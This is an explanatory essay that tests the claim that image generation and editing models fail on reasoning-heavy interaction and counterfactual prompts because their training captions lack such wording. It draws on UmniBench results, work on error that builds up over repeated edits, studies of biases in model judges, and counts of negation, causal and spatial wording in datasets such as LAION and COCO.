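# Why image generation and editing models fail on reasoning-heavy prompts that are absent from their training data

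## How image models learn from captions and editing instructions

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Image editors change an existing picture according to a written instruction, and many recent systems do both. These systems do fairly well when the request spells out what should be visible. They do worse when the prompt leaves the result unstated, such as how a pool looks after someone drops a marble into it, or when it asks for a world in which some familiar fact no longer holds. A common explanation is that models rarely do better than their training data, which lacks prompts of this kind. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the data look like and what a network does with them.

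### Pairs and triplets

A generator learns from images paired with captions that describe them. An editor learns from triplets of a source image, an instruction and the edited image. Pairs are plentiful because people post pictures with text beside them, but triplets are scarce, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) made their own for *InstructPix2Pix*. They wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a caption that would fit the result, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them and used it to generate 454,445 more. From "photograph of a girl riding a horse", for instance, the model produced the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the new caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon".

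Next, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generated a picture from each caption. Two separate runs tend to produce two unrelated girls, so Brooks and colleagues made the runs share part of their internal computation. They generated 100 candidate pairs of pictures for each pair of captions and kept pairs in which the change in the picture matched the change in the caption. They then dropped the captions from the triplet. Every "after" picture in a set built this way is therefore one that an existing generator could already draw from a caption.

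Current systems train on a mix of captioned images and editing examples. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) trained Qwen-Image-2.0, which both generates and edits images, on a 9:1 ratio of captioned images to editing examples at first, and later on a 7:3 ratio.

### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They usually work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that an autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that turns an image into the latent, a smaller array of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Qwen's autoencoder keeps 64 numbers for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 1024 by 1024 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A separate encoder turns the text into a list of vectors, $c$. In Qwen-Image-2.0, that encoder is Qwen3-VL,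 a language model that also takes images as input, and its weights stay fixed while the image network trains.

For one round of flow training, take the latent $z_0$ of a training image, some random noise $z_1$ of the same shape, and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, and blend them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate of the difference $z_1 - z_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Training lowers the squared error of that output across the whole dataset. Teams usually add a shorter phase afterwards that rewards good-looking pictures and close agreement with the prompt, but most of the learning happens in the first phase, where the error does not measure whether a ball of a given weight would float.

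A squared error is smallest at the mean. The best possible output therefore corresponds to an average over all the training pictures that are compatible with the blend and the text, and *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the trained network in just these terms. Writing $v$ for the network's output, its current estimate of the clean picture is

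$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - t\,v(z_t, t, c)$$

To make a new picture, start from pure noise at $t = 1$, compute $v$, move a small step $\Delta$ against it, and repeat until $t = 0$:

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\,v(z_t, t, c)$$

With 40 equal steps, the first step covers a fortieth of the distance to the estimate, and the last covers all that remains. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. (Qwen's full model does take 40 steps. A compressed version gets by with 4.)

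At the first step, the noise contains no information about any picture, so the estimate depends only on the text. Later estimates depend increasingly on what has already formed in the picture, but the text remains available throughout. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the text vectors and image patches are in one sequence, and the attention layers let every patch use information from every word. Samplers usually also amplify the text's influence at each step, a technique called guidance. The basic procedure has no separate stage for reasoning about the prompt. If the marble should end up on the bottom of the pool, that information has to come from either the text encoder or an association between words and pictures that the image network learned in training.

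Diffusion models in the narrower sense follow the same basic scheme. According to *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), they differ in how they blend in the noise and in what the network predicts, which in many of them is the noise itself. Editing needs only a small change. Brooks and colleagues stacked the latent of the source picture onto the noisy latent as extra input, and fed in the instruction, such as "Have her ride a dragon", through the input previously used for the caption.

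### Pictures as sequences of tokens

Autoregressive image models work more like language models. Here, too, an encoder reduces the picture to a grid of vectors, but it then swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. The picture becomes a grid of whole numbers $k_1, \dots, k_N$, called tokens, and a transformer learns to predict each one from the prompt and the tokens before it:

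$$p(k_1, \dots, k_N \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(k_i \mid k_1, \dots, k_{i-1}, c)$$

The usual order is row by row from the top. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) uses 729 tokens for a 384-by-384-pixel image, and *LongCat-Next* (2026) extends the scheme to language, images and audio in one model.

A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, but a plain autoregressive model cannot change a token once it has generated it. If the upper rows wrongly show a marble floating on the water, later tokens cannot correct them. In training, the earlier tokens come from a real picture, while in use they are the model's own samples. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) points out that departures from the real sequence can accumulate, though a departure need not be a mistake, since many different pictures can be plausible.

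The two families overlap. In BLIP3o-NEXT, an autoregressive model first predicts image tokens, and its internal states for those tokens then guide a diffusion model that generates the final image.

### Models that read as well as draw

A unified multimodal model reads images and text and also generates and edits images. *UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition the aim that these abilities should reinforce one another. A model that can correctly answer "does a marble float?" should also be able to draw the marble sinking, but whether it does may depend on how its parts connect.

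In loosely coupled designs, information passes mainly one way, from the language part to the image part. Liu and colleagues give the example of UniPic2, where a small linear layer feeds the language part's output into a diffusion model and no information passes back. Their example of a tightly coupled design, where information passes both ways, is Bagel. It has separate weights for understanding and generation, and each set processes its own tokens. The attention layers run across both sets of tokens, so each side can use information from the other during processing.

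Other papers classify these models a little differently. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) treats purely autoregressive models as a separate family, puts Bagel under "deep fusion", and puts Qwen-Image, the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0, under "shallow fusion". That last category is close to what *Argus-Unified* (2026) also calls loosely coupled, a separate diffusion model on top of a pretrained vision-language model. All these labels describe the information flow that an architecture permits, and a model may not use all of it. *DiFuse* (2026) reports that the flow remains largely one-sided across the various designs: the understanding side commonly steers generation, but few systems reuse the generator's intermediate states for understanding. So I would not take "tightly coupled" as proof that knowledge moves freely inside a model.

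### Inside and outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of text and image pairs it learned from and how often each kind occurs. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes the test prompt "A beach ball and a marble in a swimming pool". A correct picture shows the ball floating and the marble on the bottom, but the prompt mentions neither fact.

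A request can fall outside the training distribution because its wording is unfamiliar, which makes $p(c)$ small for the text $c$. For example, "Inflated vinyl sphere, buoyant, in chlorinated basin" describes an ordinary holiday snapshot in words that hardly anybody uses. The picture $x$ can also be unfamiliar, which makes $p(x)$ small. A glass marble floating on the surface of a pool is easy to ask for in plain words, but few photographs show one. In other cases, the text and the picture are both common but rarely paired, so $p(x \mid c)$ is small for the correct picture. Many texts mention dropping something into a pool, and many photographs show things lying at the bottom of one, but if the captions name the thing and leave out the fall, the network has little data from which to learn the connection.

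These problems need different fixes. Rewording the prompt fixes unfamiliar wording, and it can also supply a missing link if the new wording states the outcome. Rewording alone does not fix an unfamiliar picture, because the network still has to assemble something new from familiar parts. Networks can sometimes do this, as the example of the girl on the dragon suggests.

Qwen's engineers make a similar division. When their model fails because its training data contained too little similar material, an automated system checks the data for a shortage and collects new examples. When the model can already draw the thing but misinterprets the instruction, or the prompt is poorly worded, the system improves the prompt instead. Unfamiliar wording and a missing link would both tend to fall into the second group, so the scheme separates picture problems from text problems more clearly than it separates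 the two text problems from each other.

### One scene, several prompts

The pool scene can be written as each of the three kinds of prompt that matter for the missing-data explanation. An attribute-style prompt describes what is visible, such as objects, colours, materials, counts and positions. An interaction prompt requires the visible result of one thing acting on another. A counterfactual prompt changes an entity, a fact or a law and requires the scene that follows. The target state is the scene a correct image must show, whether or not the prompt describes it.

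| Form | Prompt | Target state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute-style | A striped beach ball floats on a swimming pool, and a green glass marble lies on the tiles below. | Ball on the surface, marble on the bottom |
| Interaction | Someone drops a striped beach ball and a green glass marble into a swimming pool. Show the pool a minute later. | Ball on the surface, marble on the bottom |
| Counterfactual (changed entity) | Replace the glass marble with a cork ball of the same size, and drop it in with the beach ball. Show the pool a minute later. | Both on the surface |
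| Counterfactual (changed law) | In a world where light things sink and heavy things float, someone drops a beach ball and a glass marble into a pool. Show the pool a minute later. | Marble on the surface, ball on the bottom |

The attribute-style and interaction prompts have the same target state. If a model succeeds on the attribute-style prompt but fails on the interaction prompt, it can evidently draw the image but has trouble working out from the interaction prompt what to draw.

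The attribute-style prompt is explicit because it describes the desired picture. The other prompts in the table are implicit because the model has to work out what the picture should show. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a related contrast between "a red sphere on a table" and "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", where a correct drawing has to obey a rule of optics. Whether a prompt is implicit is a separate question from whether the picture is unfamiliar. If someone wrote out the last target state in full ("a glass marble floats on a pool and a beach ball lies on the bottom"), the prompt would be explicit, but the picture would be just as unfamiliar.

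Counterfactual prompts also vary in how strange their pictures are. A floating glass marble, for example, is a stranger sight than a floating cork ball. Liu and colleagues mostly use less strange ones, in which one entity replaces another. In their example, an elephant replaces a lion that is hunting a zebra, and the correct picture shows the elephant and the zebra peacefully side by side.

Editing instructions can also either state the result or describe only the action that causes it. For a photograph of the pool, "add a green marble on the bottom" states where the marble ends up, which "drop a green marble into the water" leaves out.

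### How model judges score pictures

To check large sets of generated pictures, researchers mostly use a model judge, a vision-language model that receives the prompt, the picture and often a list of questions. Sun and colleagues have one language model write questions for each prompt, based on what the prompt implies. A second model describes the picture, answers the questions and gives a score for each, and the scores are averaged. Yu and colleagues use a stricter checklist, in which a picture of a single knowledge point counts as correct only if it passes every required item. Their judge agreed with human labels on 94.5% of the items but on only 88.1% of whole pictures, since one misjudged item can change the verdict on a picture. It also missed about a fifth of the errors that humans had marked.

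Judges also respond to things unrelated to the request. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges of edited images and found that an invented majority opinion raised their ratings and a small irrelevant sticker shifted them. For the worst-affected judge, showing two candidate edits in the opposite order reversed 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the same query reversed 10.5%.

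When automatic judges score images made from counterfactual prompts, their most worrying error is a preference for the familiar. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) paired correct pictures of less typical things with wrong pictures of more typical ones. One prompt was for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch further back. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Humans chose the correct picture in 82 to 91% of pairs, depending on the subject matter. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken as a judge, chose it in 51 to 56%. A judge with this bias may give too high a score to an image model that ignores a counterfactual prompt and draws the ordinary scene.

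## The argument and the experiment it was offered to explain

In UmniBench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark for unified models, each model generates an image, edits it twice and answers questions about its own results, with no outside judge. All eight unified models scored lower at each step. The paper closes with two explanations. One is that errors accumulate from image to image, and the other is the argument from missing training data.

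### The argument in numbered steps

1. Models can hardly perform better than their training set.
2. The text in that set usually consists of clear, precise descriptions of attributes, and dataset builders filter their data to keep it so.
3. Interaction and counterfactual prompts mostly require reasoning.
4. That pattern does not appear in the training set.
5. So models fail when they generate or edit pictures from such prompts.

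The experiment tested only the conclusion, by measuring how far scores fall on interaction and counterfactual prompts. Liu and colleagues wrote those prompts to require reasoning, but they report no check of how much inference each one takes. They examined no training set, so they assert what such sets contain and leave out, and they also assert that models can hardly outdo them. (They add that models with two-way information flow reason better, which is a claim about architecture and needs its own test.)

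The fourth premise is that reasoning-heavy prompts are absent from the training data. UmniBench's project web page, *Unified Understand and Generation Model Oriented Omni-dimensional Benchmark*, has a weaker version, in which they are "rare in training sets". If such prompts are absent, any success on them has to come from generalisation, whereas if they are only rare, success should vary with how rare each kind is, and adding more examples is an obvious remedy.

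Read strictly, the argument also predicts more failure than the experiment found. If a model cannot go beyond its training set, and that set has no interaction prompts, the model should fail on nearly all of them. GPT-4o answered 80.62% of the questions about its interaction pictures correctly. Some of those correct answers must be guesses, but the argument can at most explain why scores drop.

### Three pictures and nine questions

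Experts chose 13 domains, such as fluids, cooking and animals. A language model proposed concepts within each domain, then wrote pairs of things, prompts and questions for them. In another round of filtering, a language model and then human experts narrowed the set to 533 cases. One rejected case was the electromagnetic force between two stationary objects, which no picture can show.

In the lion and zebra example, the generation prompt places the two animals in a scene and specifies details of each. Questions 1 to 3 cover the scene and two of the details. The interaction prompt then has the lion hunt the zebra. It also changes a detail, usually to something odd such as a red mane, so that the model has to answer from the picture rather than from common sense. Question 4 covers the changed detail, and questions 5 and 6 cover the hunt. The counterfactual prompt replaces the lion with an elephant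 and changes one more detail, which question 7 covers. Questions 8 and 9 cover the interaction between the elephant and the zebra, which should be peaceful.

The last step is difficult for a reason that has little to do with missing knowledge. If the picture depicts the hunt well, the zebra in it is fleeing. Editors usually should change only what the prompt names, but one that only swaps the animals here produces a zebra fleeing from an elephant.

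The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. Bagel-Think is the Bagel model with a written reasoning step before it draws.

| Model | Generation | Interaction | Counterfactual | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagel-Think | 87.39 | 80.03 | 66.58 | 77.85 |
| GPT-4o | 83.29 | 80.62 | 65.83 | 76.49 |
| OmniGen2 | 84.84 | 59.66 | 47.34 | 63.56 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 76.20 | 42.45 | 38.47 | 51.90 |

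### Details fell as far as outcomes

Scores for single questions test the argument better than the stage averages do. "Make the mane red" is an ordinary attribute instruction, a kind that training data supposedly cover well. If missing reasoning prompts were the main cause of the decline, models should still do well on the changed details and do badly on the outcomes.

They did about equally badly on both. Bagel-Think, Bagel, Ovis-U1, UniPic2 and GPT-4o together answered 78.3% of the questions about changed details correctly at the interaction stage and 65.0% at the counterfactual stage. For outcomes, the figures are 79.0% and 63.6%. (The other three models have suspicious scores on question 4, so this comparison leaves them out.)

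The comparison between Bagel and Bagel-Think supports the same conclusion. The written reasoning step raised the score on the changed detail from 71.67 to 83.11 at the interaction stage and from 62.66 to 70.73 at the counterfactual stage. On the outcome questions, where reasoning should help most, the two versions scored within about a point of each other.

This fits poorly with the missing-data argument but does not refute it. The changed details are deliberately odd, so they may instead be hard because few training pictures show red manes. The outcomes mostly agree with common sense, so a model can guess without the picture that an elephant and a zebra get along. Liu and colleagues worded the outcome questions abstractly to prevent this, but they do not report how well models answer them without the picture, so the outcome scores could be too high by an unknown amount.

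Some prompts also leave little to infer. In one of the two cases that the paper illustrates, a chrome pitcher pours water into a glass, and the counterfactual prompt replaces the water pitcher with a syrup pitcher. The model should have to infer that syrup pours more slowly, but the prompt describes the syrup as "showing a more viscous and slow movement". The earlier interaction prompt also mentions the smooth flow of the water. Both prompts are largely explicit by the definition used for the pool scene, so a model that fails on the syrup has failed to draw something the prompt described.

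In the other illustrated case, GPT-4o drew a seed ungerminated and changed the word on a label from "GROW" to "WAIT", as the prompt required. OmniGen2 produced nearly the same picture three times, with the old word still on the label and a large dark patch in the last version. Changing the word takes no reasoning about seeds, so OmniGen2's failure to change it looks like an editing failure.

### How errors carry over

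The paper's other explanation is that each edit begins with the previous picture, so if that picture is wrong, the next one probably will be too. Liu and colleagues add that models usually train on well-filtered images but here have to edit generated ones, whose noise grows with each edit into distorted textures and blotches of colour.

In the simplest version, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one wrong picture makes every later picture wrong too. The picture after step $k$ is then correct with probability $p^k$. If $p = 0.9$, accuracy falls from 90% to 81% to 73% over the three stages, even if the prompts don't get harder.

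That is too pessimistic for UmniBench, because a later edit can remove an earlier mistake. If the mane stayed brown, the error disappears along with the lion. A missing zebra does more lasting harm. Let $q$ be the chance of getting a correct picture from a faulty one, and let $S_k$ be the chance that the picture after step $k$ is correct:

$$S_k = p\,S_{k-1} + q\,(1 - S_{k-1})$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, the values for the three stages are 90%, 85% and 82.5%. When every step is equally hard, each drop is $p - q$ times the previous one, so the drops get smaller.

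The strongest models show the opposite pattern. Bagel-Think lost 7.4 points from the first stage to the second and 13.5 from the second to the third. GPT-4o lost 2.7 and then 14.8. Steady compounding cannot produce a larger second drop, so either the counterfactual stage is inherently harder or the damage to the picture grows faster than the formula allows. The formula is also only a rough guide because UmniBench's scores measure correct answers rather than correct pictures.

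There is good evidence that errors accumulate over repeated edits. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) repeatedly told editing models to "Make everything unchanged", and the picture still drifted. They then trained each model on its own drifted outputs, using about 2,000 pairs of pictures and instructions and no reasoning data. For one model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the share of ten-edit sessions with no failed edits rose from 3% to 44%. Accumulated error can therefore be partly fixed without adding the reasoning data that the missing-data argument says models lack.

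### How far the editing-only test removes accumulated error

Liu and colleagues also scored editors separately. A fixed generator made the first picture and Qwen3-VL answered the questions, so only the editor varied. Nano Banana, Google's image model, scored 77.02 on the interaction stage and 70.18 on the counterfactual stage. Qwen-Image-Edit's score fell further, from 80.82 to 64.09.

The set-up removes one of the two sources of accumulated error, because an editor no longer starts from a bad first picture that it made itself. But the counterfactual edit still starts from the same editor's output at the interaction stage, including any mistakes and noise. A cleaner test, which the paper does not report, would have people check the interaction pictures and start every editor from a correct one, or ask for the elephant and the zebra from scratch.

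A partial substitute comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*. They ran three edits in a row on real photographs, and every instruction was explicit, such as removing a door or painting an airplane blue. With nothing to infer, any decline in success per edit has to come from the chain itself. An automatic checker, which agreed with human raters 81.3% of the time, gave these results:

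| Editor | First edit correct | All three correct | All three, if each edit succeeded as often as the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana | 70.70% | 35.35% | 35.3% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.90% | 22.55% | 38.7% |

Nano Banana's result is what multiplying its success rates on single edits predicts, so there is no sign that earlier edits made later ones harder. UmniBench has separate questions for each picture, so earlier failures lower later scores only through damage carried over in the picture. Nano Banana seems to suffer little such damage over three edits, so its fall of 6.84 points on UmniBench may be due mostly to the counterfactual prompts. This inference is tentative, because its success rate on single edits in EdiVal-Agent also varied, between 68% and 73%.

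Accumulated error could, however, account for most of Qwen-Image-Edit's 16.73-point fall on UmniBench. Among chains with no earlier mistake, its success rate fell from 72.9% on the first edit to 60.4% on the second and 51.2% on the third. Its pictures also became brighter with each edit and developed white streaks. When Chen and colleagues combined the three instructions into one prompt, which avoids the intermediate pictures, Qwen-Image-Edit got all three right more often (27.62%, up from 22.55%). Nano Banana did worse with the combined prompt.

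Newer editors accumulate less error over short chains. In the ten-edit sessions of Zhao and colleagues, which also contained only explicit instructions, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 got everything right in 98% of sessions after three edits, 43% after five and 3% after ten. After ten edits, GPT-Image-2 was still at 96% and Nano Banana Pro at 91%. *ACEdit* (2026) considers chains of three to five edits too short for drift to build up. That is fair for the newest editors, but clearly not for the version of Qwen-Image-Edit that Chen and colleagues tested. If somebody reran UmniBench with GPT-Image-2, accumulated error would be a weak explanation for a low counterfactual score.

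Much of the damage also affects parts of the picture that UmniBench has no questions about. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) found that every editor it tested became much worse at preserving the background over several edits. In a case study in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Nano Banana changed a girl's expression in one comic panel while editing a different panel. Faults like these lower an UmniBench score only when they spread to something a question covers.

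### Figures that do not match

The paper's text gives average scores of 83.99 for generation, 72.76 for interaction and 59.55 for counterfactual prompts, but the rows of its main table average 84.7, 68.8 and 56.5. An older set of results for GPT-4o may explain part of the discrepancy. The text gives a gap of 4.14 points between GPT-4o and Bagel-Think, which fits GPT-4o's overall score of 73.71 on UmniBench's web page but not the 76.49 in the paper's table. But substituting the web page's GPT-4o scores into the table does not reproduce the averages in the text, so their origin remains unclear.

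The discrepancy affects the interpretation because the larger drop comes at the counterfactual stage in the text (13.2 points, after a drop of 11.2) but at the interaction stage in the table (15.9 points, followed by a drop of 12.4).

Question 4 makes this worse. OmniGen2, OneCAT and Lumina-DiMOO all scored exactly 39.96 on it, which is 213 correct answers out of 533. Three equally able models making independent mistakes would get the same score only about once in a thousand tries. Perhaps all three gave the same default answer every time, or the scoring script failed in the same way for each. The effect is largest for OmniGen2, whose interaction score rises from 59.7 to 70.3 without question 4. Without these three models, the remaining five average 86.7, 78.8 and 64.1, and the second drop, at the counterfactual stage, is again larger, at nearly twice the first.

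The single-ability results also have problems. The text ranks Nano Banana first on interaction edits with an overall score of 77.63, but in the table Qwen-Image-Edit is first on interaction and Nano Banana's overall score is 73.68. Janus and Janus Pro, two different generators, have identical scores on both later stages, and so do OneCAT and PixArt-α. Qwen3-VL's question-answering scores match MagicBrush's editing scores. Some of these rows were probably copied by mistake.

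Step1X-Edit's score of 26.30 on UmniBench's interaction edits also looks wrong, because the much older InstructPix2Pix scored 65.39. On the explicit first edits of Chen and colleagues, Step1X-Edit succeeded 61.89% of the time and InstructPix2Pix 37.41%. A real weakness at interactions could reverse the order, but a gap of 39 points looks more like a failed run.

The general decline holds despite these caveats, since it appears in every unified model in the table. Differences of a few points between models or stages are much less reliable.

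### Failures of drawing and failures of seeing

When a model answers questions about its own picture, a wrong answer can mean that it drew the scene wrongly or that it misread a correct drawing. Let $d$ be the chance that the picture is correct and $s$ the chance that the model then answers correctly. Let $g$ be the chance that it gives the expected answer anyway when the picture is wrong, through luck or common sense. Its score is

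$$a = d\,s + (1-d)\,g$$

With $g = 0.3$, a model scores 66% if it draws correctly 60% of the time and reads 90% of its correct pictures properly, or if it draws correctly 80% of the time and reads 75% of its correct pictures properly. Bagel-Think's counterfactual score is about 66%, and we can't tell from the score alone which kind of model it is. The missing-data argument is about drawing, so evaluating it requires knowing how often the model draws correctly.

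The paper's results show how much the score can depend on the model that answers questions about the images. In the test of understanding, GPT-4o generates the pictures and FLUX.1-Fill edits them, while different models answer the questions. The overall score ranges from 36.07 with BLIP-VQA, an older model, to 75.14 with Kimi-VL-A3B. Even with the same image generator and editor, this 39-point difference is larger than the largest gap between unified models in the main table.

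Both kinds of failure occur elsewhere. *UniCorn* (2026) describes unified models that can point out the errors in an image but cannot draw the same scene correctly. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, had models describe an image, redraw it from the description and then reason about the redrawn version. Even strong models often struggled with the last step, though there too the cause could be a bad redrawing.

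Liu and colleagues asked 24 volunteers to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, and the ratings correlated with UmniBench's scores at 0.83 across cases. This is decent evidence that cases with low scores tend to have worse pictures. However, the correlation doesn't help establish the size of the drop between stages, because it would stay the same if the models misread every counterfactual picture slightly more often.

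Other benchmarks separate understanding from generation. *Unison* tests them both together and apart, so researchers can attribute a failure to one or the other. The supplement to *Quantifying the Gap* (2026) compares two outside judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Their scores correlated at 0.97, and neither judge favoured its own company's image model. Using the same outside judge for every model in UmniBench would at least hold the reading side constant. But two judges could agree closely and still be wrong about counterfactual pictures, since both could share the bias toward familiar scenes that Roy and colleagues found.

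## What training captions and editing instructions contain

Liu and colleagues give no counts to support their premise that training text lacks reasoning. Other researchers have counted particular kinds of wording in large open datasets, and their results support the weaker claim that wording about causes and conditions is rare.

### From alt text to synthetic captions

Many captions start out as alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. LAION is a family of open datasets that pair web images with their alt text, with up to billions of pairs in a dataset. Stable Diffusion learned from such pairs. People rarely write alt text to describe the picture carefully. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) gives examples from LAION-400M, including "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings".

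Dataset builders remove many of the mismatches with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors $u$ and $v$. They compute the cosine similarity

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and discard pairs that score below some threshold. A pair can score well simply because the image contains the same words as the caption. In a sample of 500 LAION pairs, *T-MARS* (2023) found lettering that matched the caption in about 40% of the images. On some images, such as book covers, the lettering was the only match. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that around 15% of all caption words in LAION-2B also appear as lettering in the image.

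CLIP is poor at recognising negation and causal order, the kind of content that the missing-data argument is about. Park and colleagues gave it photographs of faces, each with a caption such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and its negation. It chose the correct caption 60.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested causal order with pairs such as "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain" and the reverse. Two standard CLIP models chose correctly 51.6% and 50.7% of the time. A CLIP filter would therefore pass true and reversed causal captions about equally often. It might still remove some captions that contain reasoning, because words about things outside the picture could lower the score, but these tests did not measure that.

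Since about 2023, developers have also replaced or supplemented alt text with captions from a vision-language model. OpenAI built a captioning model for DALL-E 3, and several other teams did something similar around that time (Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan et al., *Getting it Right*, 2024). *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) found that a single synthetic caption tends to contain more visual information than a single web caption, but the best training set in that study mixed both kinds and still needed the similarity filter.

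Recent pipelines have more steps. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering. A Qwen-VL model wrote the captions for one part of the data, and these are more descriptive and structured than the originals. Further filters remove overlong captions and refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image." *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) follows the methods of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Its pipeline starts from over 10 billion raw pairs, and its captioner describes different aspects of each image in separate fields, in English and Chinese.

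Captioning instructions can rule out reasoning. *BlendFusion* (2026) instructs its captioner to describe only what is clearly observable, in a short, neutral and concrete sentence. An optional filter then drops image-caption pairs with low CLIP scores, which can result from a wrong caption or an image that is hard to describe reliably.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a pool with the alt text "Leo dropped his marble in again, so Grandad has to dive for it." A captioner with BlendFusion's instructions might write "A green glass marble lies on blue tiles under clear water." This describes the picture better, but it leaves out that the marble was dropped. Liu and colleagues describe this aspect of current practice fairly well.

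A model could also learn about causes from images. Symbiotic-MoE's training data include over 100 million image pairs and multi-image sequences, which could show an action and its result even if no caption contains a causal word.

### How rare the wording is

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched several datasets for words about position, number, absence and time. They then checked 100 hits of each kind by hand to see how often the words described something visible in the picture. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of texts that pass this check.

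| Dataset | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B (web alt text) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data (several sources) | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo take images as input but do not generate them. For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. Colours are also easier to learn from few examples, because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

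Negation words occur in 0.8% of LAION-2B captions, but checking by hand showed that only about one hit in eight describes something absent from the picture. The counts also depend on the search terms. Chatterjee and colleagues searched for 11 spatial terms and found about 6 per 100 LAION captions and 21 per 100 COCO captions. Their figures are probably so much higher because the list includes size words such as "large" and ambiguous ones such as "right".

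*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of text-to-image models, describes a "near-total absence of explicit negations" in training data. It cites negations in about 0.4% of captions in COCO, 0.6% in LAION-400M, 1.63% in CC3M and 2.5% in CC12M (the last two are also collections of web images). Because the datasets are huge, these small shares can still amount to many captions. Park and colleagues put the LAION-400M figure at 0.70%, which is 2.9 million captions.

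Combinations of these features are much rarer. Vatsa and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 2% of samples show more than five of something and fewer than 5% have several spatial relations. If these two features and negation were independent, all three would occur together in at most about 6 captions per million, or roughly 2,400 in a dataset of 400 million. The survey suggests that the true number is lower, because the features tend to occur together less often than chance would predict.

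Causal wording is about as rare as the hand-checked negations. Weng and colleagues searched about 5.2 million LAION-400M captions for terms such as "because", "lead to" and "result in". They found 4,026 matching captions (0.08%), which would scale to roughly 320,000 in the full dataset. In COCO, they found 53 among 415,795 captions. These counts only show that the words appear, not that they describe the picture. If only one match in eight did, as with negation, LAION-400M would contain about 40,000 useful examples.

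The closest figure for conditional wording comes from Qasemi, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues (2023). *Preconditioned Visual Language Inference with Weak Supervision* searched 17 million captions for patterns built on words such as "if", "unless" and "so that", and extracted 34,000 examples, or 0.2%, such as "Swimming pools have cold water in the winter unless they are heated". Sentences like this state conditions on everyday facts, so the 0.2% does not measure how many captions ask counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if heavy things floated.

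Word counts also miss a lot of causal content, because English often expresses causes without a causal conjunction. "Ice cream melting on a hot pavement" describes a cause and its visible result but contains none of the words on Weng and colleagues' list. Verbs such as "pour", "hunt" and "break" also express causation. The counts therefore probably understate how much training text describes interactions. They are a better guide for counterfactual prompts, because people captioning photographs of the real world seldom have a reason to describe how it could be different.

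### Why captions leave these things out

Kamath and colleagues attribute the gaps to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Hardly anyone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball would write that the ball will fall afterwards. A person who sees a cat and a dog doesn't mention the absence of parrots. An older study of captions, *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016), supports the view that what gets mentioned is largely up to the writer. Each photograph in its main dataset, Flickr30K, has five descriptions. Of the photographs with at least one description containing a negation, 86% had only one.

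Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by having people caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. Each number is the count of captions, out of 100, that correctly used that kind of wording.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (part of Molmo's data) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
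| Kamath and colleagues' own | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

COCO told its original annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, which helps explain the low share of time words. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions call for counts and positions, and both became more common while time words did not. Only the last set calls for all four. In a separate test, people who had to write longer captions used more of the wording they already tended to use, but not more of the rest.

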